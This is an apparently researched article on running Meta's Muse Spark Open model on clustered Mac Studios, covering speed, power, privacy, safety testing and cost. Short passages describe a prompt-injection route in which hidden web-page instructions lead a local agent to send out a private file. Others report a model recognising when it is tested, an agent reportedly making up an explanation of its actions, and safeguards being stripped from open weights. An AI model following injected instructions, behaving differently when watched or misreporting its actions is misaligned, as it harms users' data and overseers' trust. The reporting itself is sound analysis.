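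For someone chatting with the model, though, the statement is close to the truth. One command starts both machines, and one answer comes back. MLX divides the model between the two Macs, so its 493GB of weights fit in their combined memory, with plenty of room for the cache. With tensor parallelism, the pair is even slightly better than Meta's description. Both chips read memory at once, for a combined 2.4TB per second, while a single M5 Ultra with a terabyte of memory would still read at 1.2TB per second.

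Software that isn't written for a cluster can use only the memory of the Mac it runs on. A video editor on Mac A has 512GB to work with, whatever Mac B is running.

"Supercomputer" is the easier half of the phrase to defend. Like the two Macs, most supercomputers are separate machines, each with its own memory, that pass messages over a fast network. Apple even gives programmers the same type of interface to RDMA that many of those systems use. But on a standard supercomputing test, Geerling's four Macs reached 3.7 trillion operations per second, while the fastest supercomputers exceed a million trillion.

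### Cluster size and failures

Thunderbolt was not designed for building networks, which limits how large a cluster can grow. Geerling could not find a Thunderbolt 5 switch, which would let many Macs connect through one central device. Without a switch, Macs can all exchange data directly only if each has a separate cable to every other, so two Macs need one cable and four need six.

Apple's technical note covers up to five Macs. Its layout for five is a ring, with each Mac connected only to its two neighbours. RDMA over Thunderbolt can't route data, so a message to any other Mac has to go through the program on a machine in between. The added delay makes the ring a poor fit for tensor parallelism. A ring suits large messages better, because the spare ports allow two or three cables between neighbours. When every Mac is connected directly to every other, JACCL can switch between the ring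 pattern and direct exchange.

The shrinking benefit of each additional Mac may be a tighter limit than the number of ports. MLX's guide lists six RDMA connections on an M3 Ultra, in principle enough to link seven Macs directly to one another, using 21 cables. In the calculation above, going from two Macs to four saves 5 milliseconds of reading per token, but going from four to eight would save only 2.5, and the exchanges would take at least as long as before.

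Reliability was a weak point in Geerling's tests, which used prerelease software. The Macs performed well "when they performed", but Geerling had to restart them all so often that he was glad to have a script for it. In a separate test over Thunderbolt without RDMA, two Macs crashed within a minute or so. These results are a year old, and Apple has since revised both the software and the setup, so they are weak evidence of how often a pair of M5 Ultras fails today.

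If one Mac fails, the other can't continue alone, because each holds half of the model and both halves are needed to produce a token. MLX's *Launching Distributed Programs* explains that `mlx.launch` watches the program on every machine and stops the rest if one fails unexpectedly. A Mac that goes to sleep can also interrupt the work, and the other can't wake it over Thunderbolt, so Apple advises owners to turn sleep off.

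Smaller faults are harder to notice. The Thunderbolt hardware doesn't confirm that a message has arrived intact, which leaves any checking to the software.

If one Mac fails, someone who owns four 512GB Macs could restart the model on two of the others. Someone with only two has to wait for the repair, because the remaining Mac can't run the 4-bit model by itself. In either case, the cache of past tokens is lost when the program stops. Unless the user's software has saved a copy, the model has to reprocess the whole context before it can continue, which may mean hundreds of thousands of tokens after a long coding session.

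## How fast it runs and what was tested

The best speed Apple has published for Muse Spark Open is 36.73 tokens per second, using four Mac Studios. The two-Mac setup in Meta's announcement is slower, though someone who reads both companies' posts could easily assume the figure applies to it. It is hard to find out how much slower two Macs are.

### Apple's benchmark

Apple took all its measurements with `mlx_lm.benchmark`, a tool in the MLX LM package that gives a model a prompt of a set length and times the reply. The sample command sends one request at a time, each for 128 tokens of output. Apple used prompts of 8,192 and 65,536 tokens, the longer one because coding agents often need large contexts. It recorded the time to the first token, the decode speed and the peak power.

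The 36.73 tokens per second comes from the shorter prompt. With the longer one, the four Macs took 40.6 seconds to produce the first token. They therefore processed about 1,600 prompt tokens per second, roughly 44 times as fast as they generate text.

Apple describes the writing speed as "well above average human reading speed". At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 1,650 words a minute, several times what most people can read. But the user doesn't read everything the model writes. If the model produces 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the user waits another 54 seconds after the first token. Reading speed also matters little in agentic work, where the user is mostly waiting for a finished job.

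Four Macs write 128 tokens in three and a half seconds. A test that short is fine for comparing machines, but it can't show whether the speed holds up over an afternoon as the chips get hot. The test also sends only one request at a time, while pipeline parallelism works best when the two Macs are working on different requests.

### What two Macs probably manage

Apple tested two Macs in both pipeline and tensor modes and put the results in a chart and tables, but its text gives a speed only for four Macs. KMUG's summary also has only the four-Mac speed, and Voorhees gave no tokens-per-second figure for either setup. None of the coverage cited here gives the two-Mac speed, the most useful number for anyone copying Meta's setup.

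Four Macs in tensor mode reach 37 tokens per second, and doubling the number of Macs should at most double the speed, so two should reach at least 18. The upper limit depends on how much of the time per token shrinks when more Macs share the work. If only the time spent reading weights shrinks, two Macs would reach about 31. But KMUG describes the gain from two Macs to four as large, and a rise from 31 to 37 would be fairly small, so a speed in the twenties is a reasonable guess for two.

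Voorhees reports that splitting a large model across several Macs makes the first token arrive up to 1.8 times faster with very large contexts, but does not say what setup this was compared with. If Apple was comparing four Macs with two in tensor mode, two would take about 73 seconds to produce the first token for the 65,536-token prompt. That estimate would be wrong if the comparison was with another setup, such as two Macs in pipeline mode.

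### Why prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs bandwidth

Each active parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The model has 42 billion active parameters, so it does about 84 billion operations for every token it reads or writes. Reading and writing differ in how many operations the chip does with each weight it fetches from memory.

In each layer, every token of the 8,192-token prompt goes to 8 of the 256 experts, so an average expert handles 256 of the prompt's tokens. The GPU can fetch that expert's weights once and apply them to all 256 tokens, whereas during decode each fetch is used for only one token.

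Processing 65,536 tokens in 40.6 seconds took at least 5,500 trillion operations, so each of the four Macs averaged at least 34 trillion per second. The true figure is higher because this leaves out the work of comparing each token with the ones before it. In the decode test, each Mac averaged less than 1 trillion operations per second. The GPU had plenty of unused capacity for arithmetic, so a faster one would have made little difference to the writing speed.

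EXO Labs, which makes the Exo software, used this split in an experiment. Willison's *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* describes how the company connected an M3 Ultra Mac Studio to a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer that is fast at arithmetic but has only a third of the Mac's memory bandwidth. The Spark handled prefill and the Mac handled decode. With an 8,192-token prompt and a small Llama model, the pair was 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone. The M5 Ultra's Neural Accelerators address the problem of slow prefill within the Mac itself.

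### A ceiling on writing speed

Bandwidth sets a limit on decode that anyone can work out. The 4-bit model's 493GB of weights, spread over 816 billion parameters, come to about 4.8 bits each:

42 billion × 4.8 bits ÷ 8 = about 25GB per token

1.2TB per second ÷ 25GB = about 47 tokens per second

Meta's statement that the M5 Ultra's bandwidth is "fast enough to read the small slice each token needs" is therefore fair if 25GB per token is considered small.

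Four Macs in tensor mode read at the same time, which raises the limit to about 190 tokens per second. Apple's result of 36.73 tokens per second is 19% of that. It is also below the limit set by one Mac's bandwidth, but one Mac can't hold the model, and even if it could, it would run below that limit too.

Using the average of 4.8 bits may overstate how fast the hardware can run the model. The model's size suggests that the parts every token uses, about 17 billion parameters, are still in 16 bits. The chip would then have to read about 48GB per token, nearly twice what the average implies.

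| Setup | Limit at 4.8 bits throughout | Limit if the shared parts are in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two Macs, pipeline | 47 tokens per second | 25 tokens per second |
| Two Macs, tensor | 95 | 50 |
| Four Macs, tensor | 190 | 100 |

The pipeline gets only one Mac's bandwidth because its machines run one at a time. Measured against the lower limits, the four Macs reached 37% of the speed their memory allows. This is less alarming, but most of the time is still unaccounted for.

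### Where the rest of the time goes

At 36.73 tokens per second, each token takes 27.2 milliseconds. The table shows how much of that time the known sources of delay can explain. The low estimate assumes 4.8 bits throughout and a delay of 7 microseconds for each of the 124 exchanges between the Macs. The high estimate assumes 16-bit shared parts and 50 microseconds per exchange.

| Cost per token on four Macs | Low estimate | High estimate |
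|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 5.3 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
| Reading the cache of 8,192 tokens | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Exchanges between the Macs | 0.9 | 6.2 |
| Unexplained | 20.6 | 10.6 |

So something else takes between 11 and 21 milliseconds. Apple hasn't published a breakdown, but there are several likely causes.

One is the number of small operations. Each of the model's 62 layers takes about 440 microseconds, and under the low estimate each Mac spends only 85 of those reading weights. Within the 440 microseconds, the GPU has to run attention, score the experts, pick eight, run them and combine their outputs. Each step is at least one separate operation with its own start-up time, and dividing a layer among four machines reduces the useful work in each operation but not the start-up time. The two handovers per layer between the GPU and the main processor add further delay.

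Whichever Mac finishes first also has to wait for the other, 124 times per token. Chips don't always read memory at their advertised rate, especially when the data they need is scattered among 256 experts.

Other hardware shows the same kind of shortfall. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon’s local AI performance with the Mac Studio* compared an M4 Max Mac Studio with a computer built on Nvidia's GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark. The Mac had twice the bandwidth, 546GB per second against 273GB. It generated text 1.8 times as fast with one model, close to what the bandwidth predicts, but only 1.5 times as fast with gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model. That model uses about 5 billion parameters per token, so reading them takes little time and fixed delays make up a larger share of the total. Splitting Muse Spark Open four ways has a similar effect, because each Mac reads the equivalent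 of only about 10 billion parameters per token.

If fixed overhead takes up most of the time, better software could make the same four Macs noticeably faster, while adding more Macs would barely increase speed. Apple tested a version of MLX released the same day as the results, so the software may well have room for improvement.

Longer contexts slow generation. With 65,536 tokens in the cache, the Macs have to read about 17GB of keys and values for every new token, on top of the weights. With that reading split across four machines, it adds 3 milliseconds per token and would lower the speed to about 33 tokens per second if nothing else changed.

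### How the two speeds combine in a long job

Suppose a coding agent works through 50 steps on four Macs. At each step it reads 2,000 new tokens, such as a source file or an error message, and writes 500. At Apple's speeds, reading the total of 100,000 tokens takes about a minute and writing 25,000 takes more than 11 minutes, so the job takes a little over 12 minutes, not counting the time to run the code.

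This assumes that the software keeps the cache from one step to the next. If it has to process the whole context again at each step, it reads about 3.2 million tokens in total, which takes 33 minutes and brings the whole job to about 44 minutes. A user with that problem would gain far more from fixing the cache than from faster decoding.

Very long prompts are slow to process, however good the software is. At 1,600 tokens per second, four Macs would need 11 minutes to read a million-token context for the first time. The real wait would be longer because the work of comparing tokens with one another grows much faster than the prompt's length. Two Macs might take 20 minutes or more.

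### Gains over the M3 Ultra

Apple also compared the M5 Ultra with the M3 Ultra, using one Mac of each kind. Muse Spark Open doesn't fit on one Mac, so these results come from Qwen 3.8 and Mistral Medium 3.5, the two smaller dense models. The M5 Ultra produced the first token up to 4.6 times as fast and wrote 1.6 times as fast. (Voorhees gives the second comparison as being with an M4 Ultra, but Apple's baseline was the M3 Ultra.)

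Memory bandwidth rose by a factor of 1.47, which explains most of the gain in writing speed. The rest may come from the new chip getting closer to its theoretical limit.

Muse Spark Open probably gains less than the dense models in both respects. Splitting it between Macs adds delays that a faster chip doesn't shorten, and its mixture-of-experts design gives each GPU smaller multiplications.

The one rough check on the writing speed from outside Apple comes from Geerling's four M3 Ultra Macs, which ran Kimi K2 Thinking at around 30 tokens per second. That model uses 32 billion parameters per token, so the cluster processed about 960 billion parameters per second. Apple's four M5 Ultras processed about 1,540 billion with Muse Spark Open, 1.6 times as many. The models and software were different, and the ratio's close match with Apple's single-machine figure is partly luck. Still, 36.73 tokens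 per second looks believable for this hardware.

### Power

With the longer prompt, a single M5 Ultra Mac Studio drew about 300 watts at its peak, compared with about 200 for the M3 Ultra. These figures also come from tests of Qwen 3.8 and Mistral Medium 3.5. If Muse Spark Open uses as much power per machine, two M5 Ultra Macs would draw about 600 watts and four would draw about 1,200.

Apple says one Mac uses "a fraction of the power used by a common toaster". Four would use about as much as one toaster. An ordinary wall socket can supply that, so the cluster needs no special wiring, although four Macs running all day would make a room noticeably warmer.

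At 1,200 watts and 36.73 tokens per second, generating a million tokens would take about seven and a half hours and use about 9 kilowatt-hours. The energy figure is likely an overestimate, because power use tends to peak during prefill, when the GPUs are busiest. During decode, they spend much of the time waiting for data or for each other.

The M5 Ultra generates tokens 1.6 times as fast as the M3 Ultra, but its peak power is 1.5 times as high, so the energy used per token has hardly changed. Prefill is up to 4.6 times as fast, so even at the higher power it uses as little as a third of the energy.

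### Meta's two demonstrations

Meta reported no speeds for the Macs. Instead, it gave the Ice Cubes and DaVinci Resolve jobs as examples, which it chose from "a range of agentic workflows".

The work on Ice Cubes included a full build, which turns source code into a working app. A build is a useful test because the compiler rejects many kinds of mistakes. But code that compiles can still leave a bug unfixed, and Meta did not describe how it checked the changes or say whether the app's maintainers accepted them.

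The video job tested more than writing code, because the model had to judge footage frame by frame and operate a complicated program. No tool can distinguish strong moments from weak ones the way a compiler catches errors in code, so a person would have to judge the result.

Meta gave no times for either job, and the omission matters most for the video. If each frame takes 250 tokens, a low guess for an image, one minute of film at 24 frames per second would need 360,000 tokens. Four Macs would take nearly four minutes to read them at the speed Apple measured with text. An hour of raw footage would take close to four hours and would not fit in a single context. The model may have skipped most frames, which would make the job much quicker.

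Meta also did not report how many attempts each job took, how often a person stepped in or how many Macs it used. The demonstrations show that the model can do this kind of work on desktop computers, but someone deciding whether to rely on it would also want to know how often it fails and how long it takes compared with the same model on a rented server.

### Independent tests

As of early December 2026, nobody outside Meta and Apple appears to have published a speed test of Muse Spark Open on Macs. In mid-November, a month after the release, KMUG was still reporting Apple's figures.

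The hardware is the obvious reason. On 10 November, Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* reported that buyers were lining up for configurations of up to 512GB. The wait for a Mac Studio was 13 to 15 weeks, so one ordered that day would arrive in February. Four Macs with 256GB each could also run the model, but few reviewers have that many.

Tom's Hardware independently tested a single M5 Ultra Mac with 256GB, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, two large models that fit on one machine. It concluded that models of this size need their own recipes for the software that runs them. It also ran AgentPerf-Local, which replays recorded agentic tasks. Most of the benchmark's work is processing prompts, which is another reason to look at Apple's 40.6 seconds before its 36.73 tokens per second.

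Some published speeds are much higher than Apple's for Muse Spark Open. RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026) lists 96.5 tokens per second for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next on one Mac, with 128,000 tokens of context. That model is far smaller, with a peak memory use of 156GB. The test also used multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them together. When the drafts are right, one pass through the weights yields more than one token.

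Apple's sample command includes no such technique, which might also speed up Muse Spark Open. The benefit is usually smaller for a mixture-of-experts model, because each drafted token may need experts that the others don't, and the chip has to fetch those too.

RigBase's entry is for an M5 Ultra with 64 GPU cores, while Tom's Hardware tested one with 80. More cores shorten prefill, so the 64-core version should take longer to produce its first token.

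RigBase's *Mac and MacBook local AI* (2026) had collected 365 results, many uploaded by owners, from 120 Mac setups by 4 December. A listing like this is a likely place for the first outside figures once the 512GB machines arrive. The most useful figures would come from running Apple's own command on two Macs in both modes, with an answer much longer than 128 tokens.

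## What Meta can and cannot see or control

People who run Muse Spark Open on their own Macs don't send Meta their prompts, so Meta can't read their code or train on it. Meta also can't tell when someone uses the model to plan a cyberattack, and it can't take the model back.

### The path of a prompt

Suppose a programmer sits at Mac A and asks the model to find a bug in a file. The text moves like this:

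1. The coding tool combines the question with the file and passes both to MLX LM, which runs on the same Macs.
2. The two Macs run the model on that text, exchanging intermediate results over the Thunderbolt cable.
3. MLX LM passes the answer back to the coding tool, which displays it or acts on it.

None of these steps requires an internet connection. The owner needs one beforehand to install the software and download the weights from Hugging Face, but after that the files are on the Macs' own drives. The owner can confirm that the model works offline by disconnecting both Macs from the internet and asking another question. If a programmer works from a laptop, the prompt travels over the home or office network but doesn't need to leave it.

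The weights can't contact Meta by themselves, because they are only numbers and only a program can open a network connection. Unsloth gives a command that starts a "server" for the model. This server runs on the owner's computer, and coding tools connect to it there, although the word "server" may suggest a cloud service.

"Meta has no control or visibility to any of that," Wang told Fried, referring to how developers use the model. The system's design supports his claim for prompts on private machines, so users don't have to take his word for it.

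Mixpeek, a company that sells data-indexing software, says the weights are gated on Hugging Face. To download from a gated page, users must log in, accept the terms and share their username and email address with the publisher. Meta can therefore learn who requested the weights from its page, but not what they did with them.

Even if Meta never receives the prompts, others might. Many coding tools save each conversation on the computer's drive, and a cloud backup program may then upload it with the owner's other files.

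### How text can still leave the desk

A developer who uses Muse Spark Open through a cloud host, such as Groq or Together AI, sends every prompt to that company. The host's terms determine how long it keeps the text and who may read it. Meta may never see any of it, but the user's privacy now depends on the host keeping to its terms rather than on the model running without a network connection.

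Meta also offers a closely related model, Muse Spark 1.2, as a hosted service. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* describes a cheaper tier of that service in which Meta uses customers' inputs and outputs to train its models. Developers can instead run Muse Spark Open on their own machines without Meta receiving any of their text.

Agents can send data out even when the model runs locally. A coding agent looking up an error message may send a search engine a query that contains private code. It may also open web pages, download software libraries or upload changes to a shared project. The model only writes a request for each of these actions, and the coding tool carries it out, so the tool's permissions determine what can leave the machine.

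This matters most when the agent reads material from strangers. A web page can contain hidden instructions to send a private file somewhere, and a model may follow them even when it runs locally. Cutting off the tool's internet access prevents this, but it also blocks web searches and anything else that needs a connection.

Meta wrote that the workflows it demonstrated with its Muse Code tool ran "entirely on-device", but did not say in the announcement whether Muse Code sends back usage data, such as crash reports or counts of which features people use. Meta's developer site, which includes its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, lists Muse Code as a product and links to the company's terms of service and privacy policy. Wang's remark was about the model and is not a promise about Muse Code. Someone with confidential code can avoid this uncertainty about Muse Code by connecting a different coding tool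 to the local server.

### The Muse agent and Jason Aten's messages

Meta also uses the name Muse for a personal AI agent, which it launched on 8 September 2026. The agent runs in a cloud environment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Users reach it through an app, the web or WhatsApp and can give it tasks such as cancelling an unused subscription. Rijo notes that the agent's model comes from the same family as Muse Spark Open. But the agent can only use information that reaches the cloud, while a local model can use the same information without sending it anywhere.

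Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Sentinel, a component Meta built to control the agent. It allows an action, blocks it or asks the user to approve it. Users can also give the agent read-only access to a service and limit a permission to one task or period. Meta's executives acknowledged that people who face too many approval requests start approving them by reflex.

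In late September Jason Aten, a technology columnist at Inc. magazine, wrote that Muse had read private messages on his Mac. He said he had not turned on Full Disk Access, the macOS setting that lets an app read all the data on a machine. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) went further, stating that Muse uploaded messages to Meta's cloud even when users told it not to.

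Meta denied it. Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026) quotes Meta spokesperson Andy Stone: "You have to enable both Full Disk Access and the Messages connector". Stone said that Muse can't read the messages otherwise, and that users can withdraw the permission at any time.

One outside test supports Meta on the technical point. In *Muse privacy and trust*, the software developer Reece (2026) describes trying to read the Messages database without Full Disk Access by adding code to a Mac app, which macOS blocked. Reece then tried to reach the database by controlling another program that had the permission, and macOS displayed a request that Aten would probably have noticed.

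These tests make an unauthorised reading unlikely, but they can't establish what happened on Aten's Mac. Muse's own account can't establish it either, because Reece concluded that the agent had made up its first explanation, that it had read Aten's notifications. Reece believed Meta's denial but doubted that technical evidence would persuade many people, given the company's record on privacy.

On 2 October Apple responded in a post for developers that some of them were using Full Disk Access in ways that could put users at risk. It said future controls would require "very explicit user action" before an app could get this access. Apple declined to comment further and did not confirm Aten's account or clear Meta.

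In August, Fortune (2026) reported similar objections to a feature that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's messages. One critic, Walsh, compared it to installing spyware. Encryption protects a message on its way to the recipient, but the recipient's Mac has to decrypt the message to display it, and other software may be able to read it there.

In November, the Muse agent unsettled some of Meta's own staff. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) describes how Muse reminded one employee, on a personal phone, to answer a message her sister had sent on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. As Walsh's objection suggests, Muse could have learned of the message without breaking Signal's encryption, from a device that had already decrypted it.

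An agent that runs on two Mac Studios could also read private messages if its owner gave it Full Disk Access. It differs from an agent whose model runs elsewhere in where the text goes next. Apple's new controls should apply to both, because macOS grants the permission to an app regardless of where its model runs. This helps explain how Apple could tighten its rules after complaints about one Muse product and promote another two weeks later. *苹果和Meta和好了，是AI逼的*, a Chinese commentary from 极客公园, interprets the two decisions similarly, saying that Apple blocks Meta from accessing users' data but welcomes a Meta model that helps it sell Macs.

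### Misuse and withdrawal

When Muse Spark Open runs on someone else's Mac, Meta cannot filter prompts and answers, keep records, ban abusive users or quickly replace a faulty version. A company can do all of this when it runs a model on its own servers.

If Meta discovered a serious flaw, it could remove the files from its Hugging Face page and publish a corrected version. But people who had already downloaded the old version could keep using it, and Unsloth and the cloud hosts have their own copies. The cloud hosts could at least delete theirs at Meta's request and watch for abuse in the meantime.

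Fried raises the concern that bad actors could remove the model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks or biological threats. Safety training works by adjusting the weights, and people who have the weights can adjust them again. Meta wants developers to adjust the weights for legitimate purposes, and PyTorch describes the tools released to help them. No known safety training reliably survives a determined attempt to undo it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) treats controlling such risks as unfinished research. Its co-authors include a researcher at Hugging Face, which distributes Meta's weights.

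The Mac version probably adds little to the danger. Someone who wants to misuse the model in private can rent servers to run it, without buying two Mac Studios. Lambert also ranked Muse Spark Open behind the best Chinese open-weight models, so a capable attacker already had alternatives. That argument is weaker if Muse Spark Open is unusually good at some dangerous task, which is one of the things safety testing should check.

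### What the safety tests cover

Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" after the extra safety training. It also evaluated the model under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, a set of rules Meta wrote for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and concluded that the model met the required thresholds. The announcement gives no safety scores. Meta put the detailed results in the model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

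Meta called an earlier version of the rules the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

Meta has published figures for earlier, closed versions of Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* compares how consistently different models refuse dangerous requests. The first Muse Spark scored 98.0 on a biology test, against 74.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and 99.6 on a severe cyber misuse test, against 99.0 for GPT-5.4.

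Those are good scores, but they don't transfer directly to a pair of Macs. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risk acceptable for "deployment within Meta AI", the company's own assistant. Meta attributed the model's refusals partly to guardrails around it, and those stay on Meta's servers when someone downloads the weights. Meta also disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the first Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

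*Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, measured what the first Muse Spark could do in a cyberattack. The model solved four of the six hardest individual challenges at least once, but it could not complete a whole attack because it did not consistently combine the steps. That result is only mildly reassuring about Muse Spark Open, because Meta built this later model for long tasks with many steps.

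Refusal scores also don't measure what a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards, which is what matters most for open weights. OpenAI tested this before it released an open-weight model in 2025. The *gpt-oss model card* reports that the ordinary version did not reach the company's threshold for high capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. OpenAI then altered the model as an attacker might, and found that it still fell short of the threshold in biology and chemistry and in cyberattacks.

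If a model can't do much harm without its safeguards, it matters less that people can remove them. Meta did not mention testing the model without its safeguards in its announcement. Its statement about thresholds would be far more informative if it covered an altered version as well as the released one.

Withholding a model is the only control that an attacker can't undo. Meta kept the stronger Muse Wonder proprietary, and *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang mentioned security and performance when explaining the company's approach.

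### The Muse Model License

After someone downloads the model, Meta's only remaining control is legal, through the licence. The licence permits commercial use, free of charge for many developers, but Meta's announcement does not specify whom the free terms exclude. For comparison, the licence for Meta's older Llama models required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The Muse licence may set a different limit.

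Meta put fewer restrictions on Muse Glimmer, its 30-billion-parameter model, than on the much larger Muse Spark Open. Glimmer has the Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, 2026), a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files, including in commercial products, with few conditions. Muse Spark Open has Meta's own Muse Model License, which still applies when someone converts the weights to another format. Unsloth labels its version with that licence too.

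To enforce the licence, Meta has to find out that someone has broken it. The software on the Macs gives Meta no information, so it depends on what people make public or report. For Llama, Meta provides an email address where anyone can report unlicensed use or violations of its acceptable use rules. This can help Meta detect violations by a company that sells a product, because customers, competitors and former employees may recognise the model or know about it, but it is unlikely to reveal violations on two Macs in a private office.

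Even when Meta learns of a violation, it can end the user's legal right to run the model but can't stop them from running it. It could sue, or ask Hugging Face and the cloud hosts to remove an unlicensed copy. Businesses have good reason to comply because they could lose contracts and money. Someone preparing a cyberattack is already risking prison, so a software licence adds very little deterrence.

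## What the hardware costs and whom it suits

A pair of Mac Studios that can run Muse Spark Open costs at least $44,598. One hosting company charges $4.25 per million output tokens for the same model, so few individuals will save money by buying the hardware. It makes more sense for people who can't send their data to a host, or who can keep the machines busy with several tasks at once.

### The price and the wait

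Apple announced the M5 Ultra Mac Studio on 25 August and began shipping most versions in September. It promised the 512GB version for "late October", and MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Chip and 512GB of RAM* (2026) expected a price well above $10,000. Meta released the model on 15 October, so for almost two weeks nobody could order the two Macs in its announcement or look up their price.

Apple began taking orders on 28 October for a Mac Studio with 512GB of memory and 1TB of storage at $22,299, as Miller reported in *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). The 512GB option requires the faster of the two M5 Ultra chips, which has 80 GPU cores. A Mac Studio with that chip and 96GB of memory costs $6,799, so upgrading to 512GB adds $15,500. The largest drive, 16TB, brings the total to $29,799.

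Apple told the first buyers to expect delivery between late November and early December. By 10 November, a newly ordered Mac Studio would not arrive until February.

Before Apple set the price, Jason Cross of Macworld estimated that two of these machines would cost over $30,000, and argued that most people should rent a cloud server instead. The actual price is almost 50% higher than $30,000, which strengthens his argument.

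### Two large Macs or four smaller ones

Meta's setup guide also covers a cluster of four 256GB Macs, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. With the faster chip, the four cost $1,402 less than the two larger Macs. The slower chip, which has 64 GPU cores, saves another $5,200. The table uses Apple's starting price of $5,499 for that chip, from the announcement quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Mac Studio 2026*.

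| Setup | Macs with 96GB each | Extra memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with 512GB, 80 GPU cores | $13,598 | $31,000 | $44,598 |
| Four with 256GB, 80 GPU cores | $27,196 | $16,000 | $43,196 |
| Four with 256GB, 64 GPU cores | $21,996 | $16,000 | $37,996 |

Apple probably didn't test the cheapest setup. It ran its single-machine tests on 512GB Macs, which all have 80 GPU cores. If its cluster used the same machines, it would cost $89,196 at current prices. Four 256GB Macs with 80 cores should be about as fast, since the model would fit in their memory too. With 64 cores, prefill could take up to 25% longer, which would raise the wait for a 65,536-token prompt from about 41 seconds to 51. Decode should slow down less, provided the 64-core chip reads its memory at the same rate.

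Four Macs are better value than two for running this model. They have twice as many GPUs, and their speed is known. If one fails, the other three still have 768GB of memory between them, enough to run the model in pipeline mode.

The large Macs still have advantages. They need one cable instead of six, and each can give a single ordinary program 512GB. They also leave more room to expand, because adding two more would bring the total memory to 2TB. TechRadar warns that the smaller Macs could be a problem with future models that need more memory per machine.

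Storage can add to the price. A 1TB drive holds the 493GB of 4-bit weights but not the 1.6TB original, which an owner would need to convert the model to another format. The retailer Abt sells a 256GB Mac with 80 GPU cores and a 2TB drive for $11,299 (*Apple Mac Studio Desktop M5 Ultra 256GB Unified Memory 2TB SSD*), which is $500 more than Apple charges for the same Mac with 1TB. Abt sells only two per customer, so someone building a cluster of four would have to buy the other two elsewhere.

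### Why memory costs so much

In March 2025 a 512GB Mac Studio with the older M3 Ultra chip cost $9,499, so a pair cost $18,998. The same $9,499 now buys one 256GB Mac with the slower M5 Ultra.

The difference is mostly due to a worldwide shortage of memory chips. TechRadar reports that Apple stopped selling the 512GB M3 Ultra in March 2026 and the 256GB version by May. Tim Cook, in his last earnings call as chief executive, called the situation "a hundred-year flood on the memory pricing".

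Upgrading from 96GB to 512GB of memory cost $9.62 per added gigabyte on the M3 Ultra and costs $37.26 on the M5 Ultra, 3.9 times as much. According to figures from the research firm IDC, cited by TechRadar, memory costs rose by roughly 350% in a year, to about 4.5 times their earlier level. If Apple's memory costs rose with the market, it has not raised its upgrade prices faster than its costs.

The price of the last step, from 256GB to 512GB, is harder to explain. Apple charges about $45 per gigabyte for it, compared with $25 per gigabyte to go from 96GB to 256GB. TechRadar suggests that the densest memory is especially scarce, but Apple doesn't disclose what it pays for memory, so some of the difference may be profit. The higher rate explains why two 256GB machines cost less than one with 512GB, a comparison made in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price* (Pandey, 2026).

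Someone who buys now also risks a fall in memory prices. If the shortage ends, the same Macs could sell new for much less, and used ones would lose value too.

### What a million tokens costs on the Macs

Suppose someone buys four 256GB Macs with the faster chip, uses them for three years and then gets nothing for them. The Macs handle one request at a time and write without pause at the best speed Apple measured:

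36.73 tokens per second × 94.6 million seconds = about 3.475 billion tokens

$43,196 ÷ 3.475 billion tokens = about $12.43 per million tokens

Electricity adds at most $1.50 per million tokens, assuming 17 cents per kilowatt-hour and peak power throughout. Two 512GB Macs would be more expensive to use. Their hardware would cost almost $19 per million tokens at 25 tokens per second, though that speed is only a guess.

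Doubleword, which hosts open-weight models, charges $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark Open. These prices are for an asynchronous service, so answers may not come straight away. At this rate, $43,196 would buy about 10 billion output tokens, which the four Macs would need almost nine years to generate.

If the Macs work only 40 hours a week, the hardware cost rises to about $52 per million tokens. Gear Live, a technology blog, argued in August that buying a Mac Studio for AI pays off for people who run models constantly, and that occasional users should pay for a hosted service. With this model, the Macs don't pay off even in constant use if they only generate text, one request at a time.

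But a host also bills for input, and a coding agent reads far more than it writes. Many of the tokens it reads are repeats, because each step sends the whole conversation again. In the 50-step coding job from the earlier speed estimates, which four Macs finish in a little over 12 minutes if they keep their cache, the model writes 25,000 tokens. The agent sends the host about 3.2 million input tokens, of which only 100,000 are new, so the bill depends on what the host charges for the repeated ones.

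| Where the job runs | Cost |
|---|---|
| Host, repeated tokens free | $0.23 |
| Host, repeated tokens at a tenth of the input price | $0.61 |
| Host, repeated tokens at the full input price | $4.06 |
| Four Macs, busy around the clock | $0.38 |
| Four Macs, busy 40 hours a week | $1.47 |

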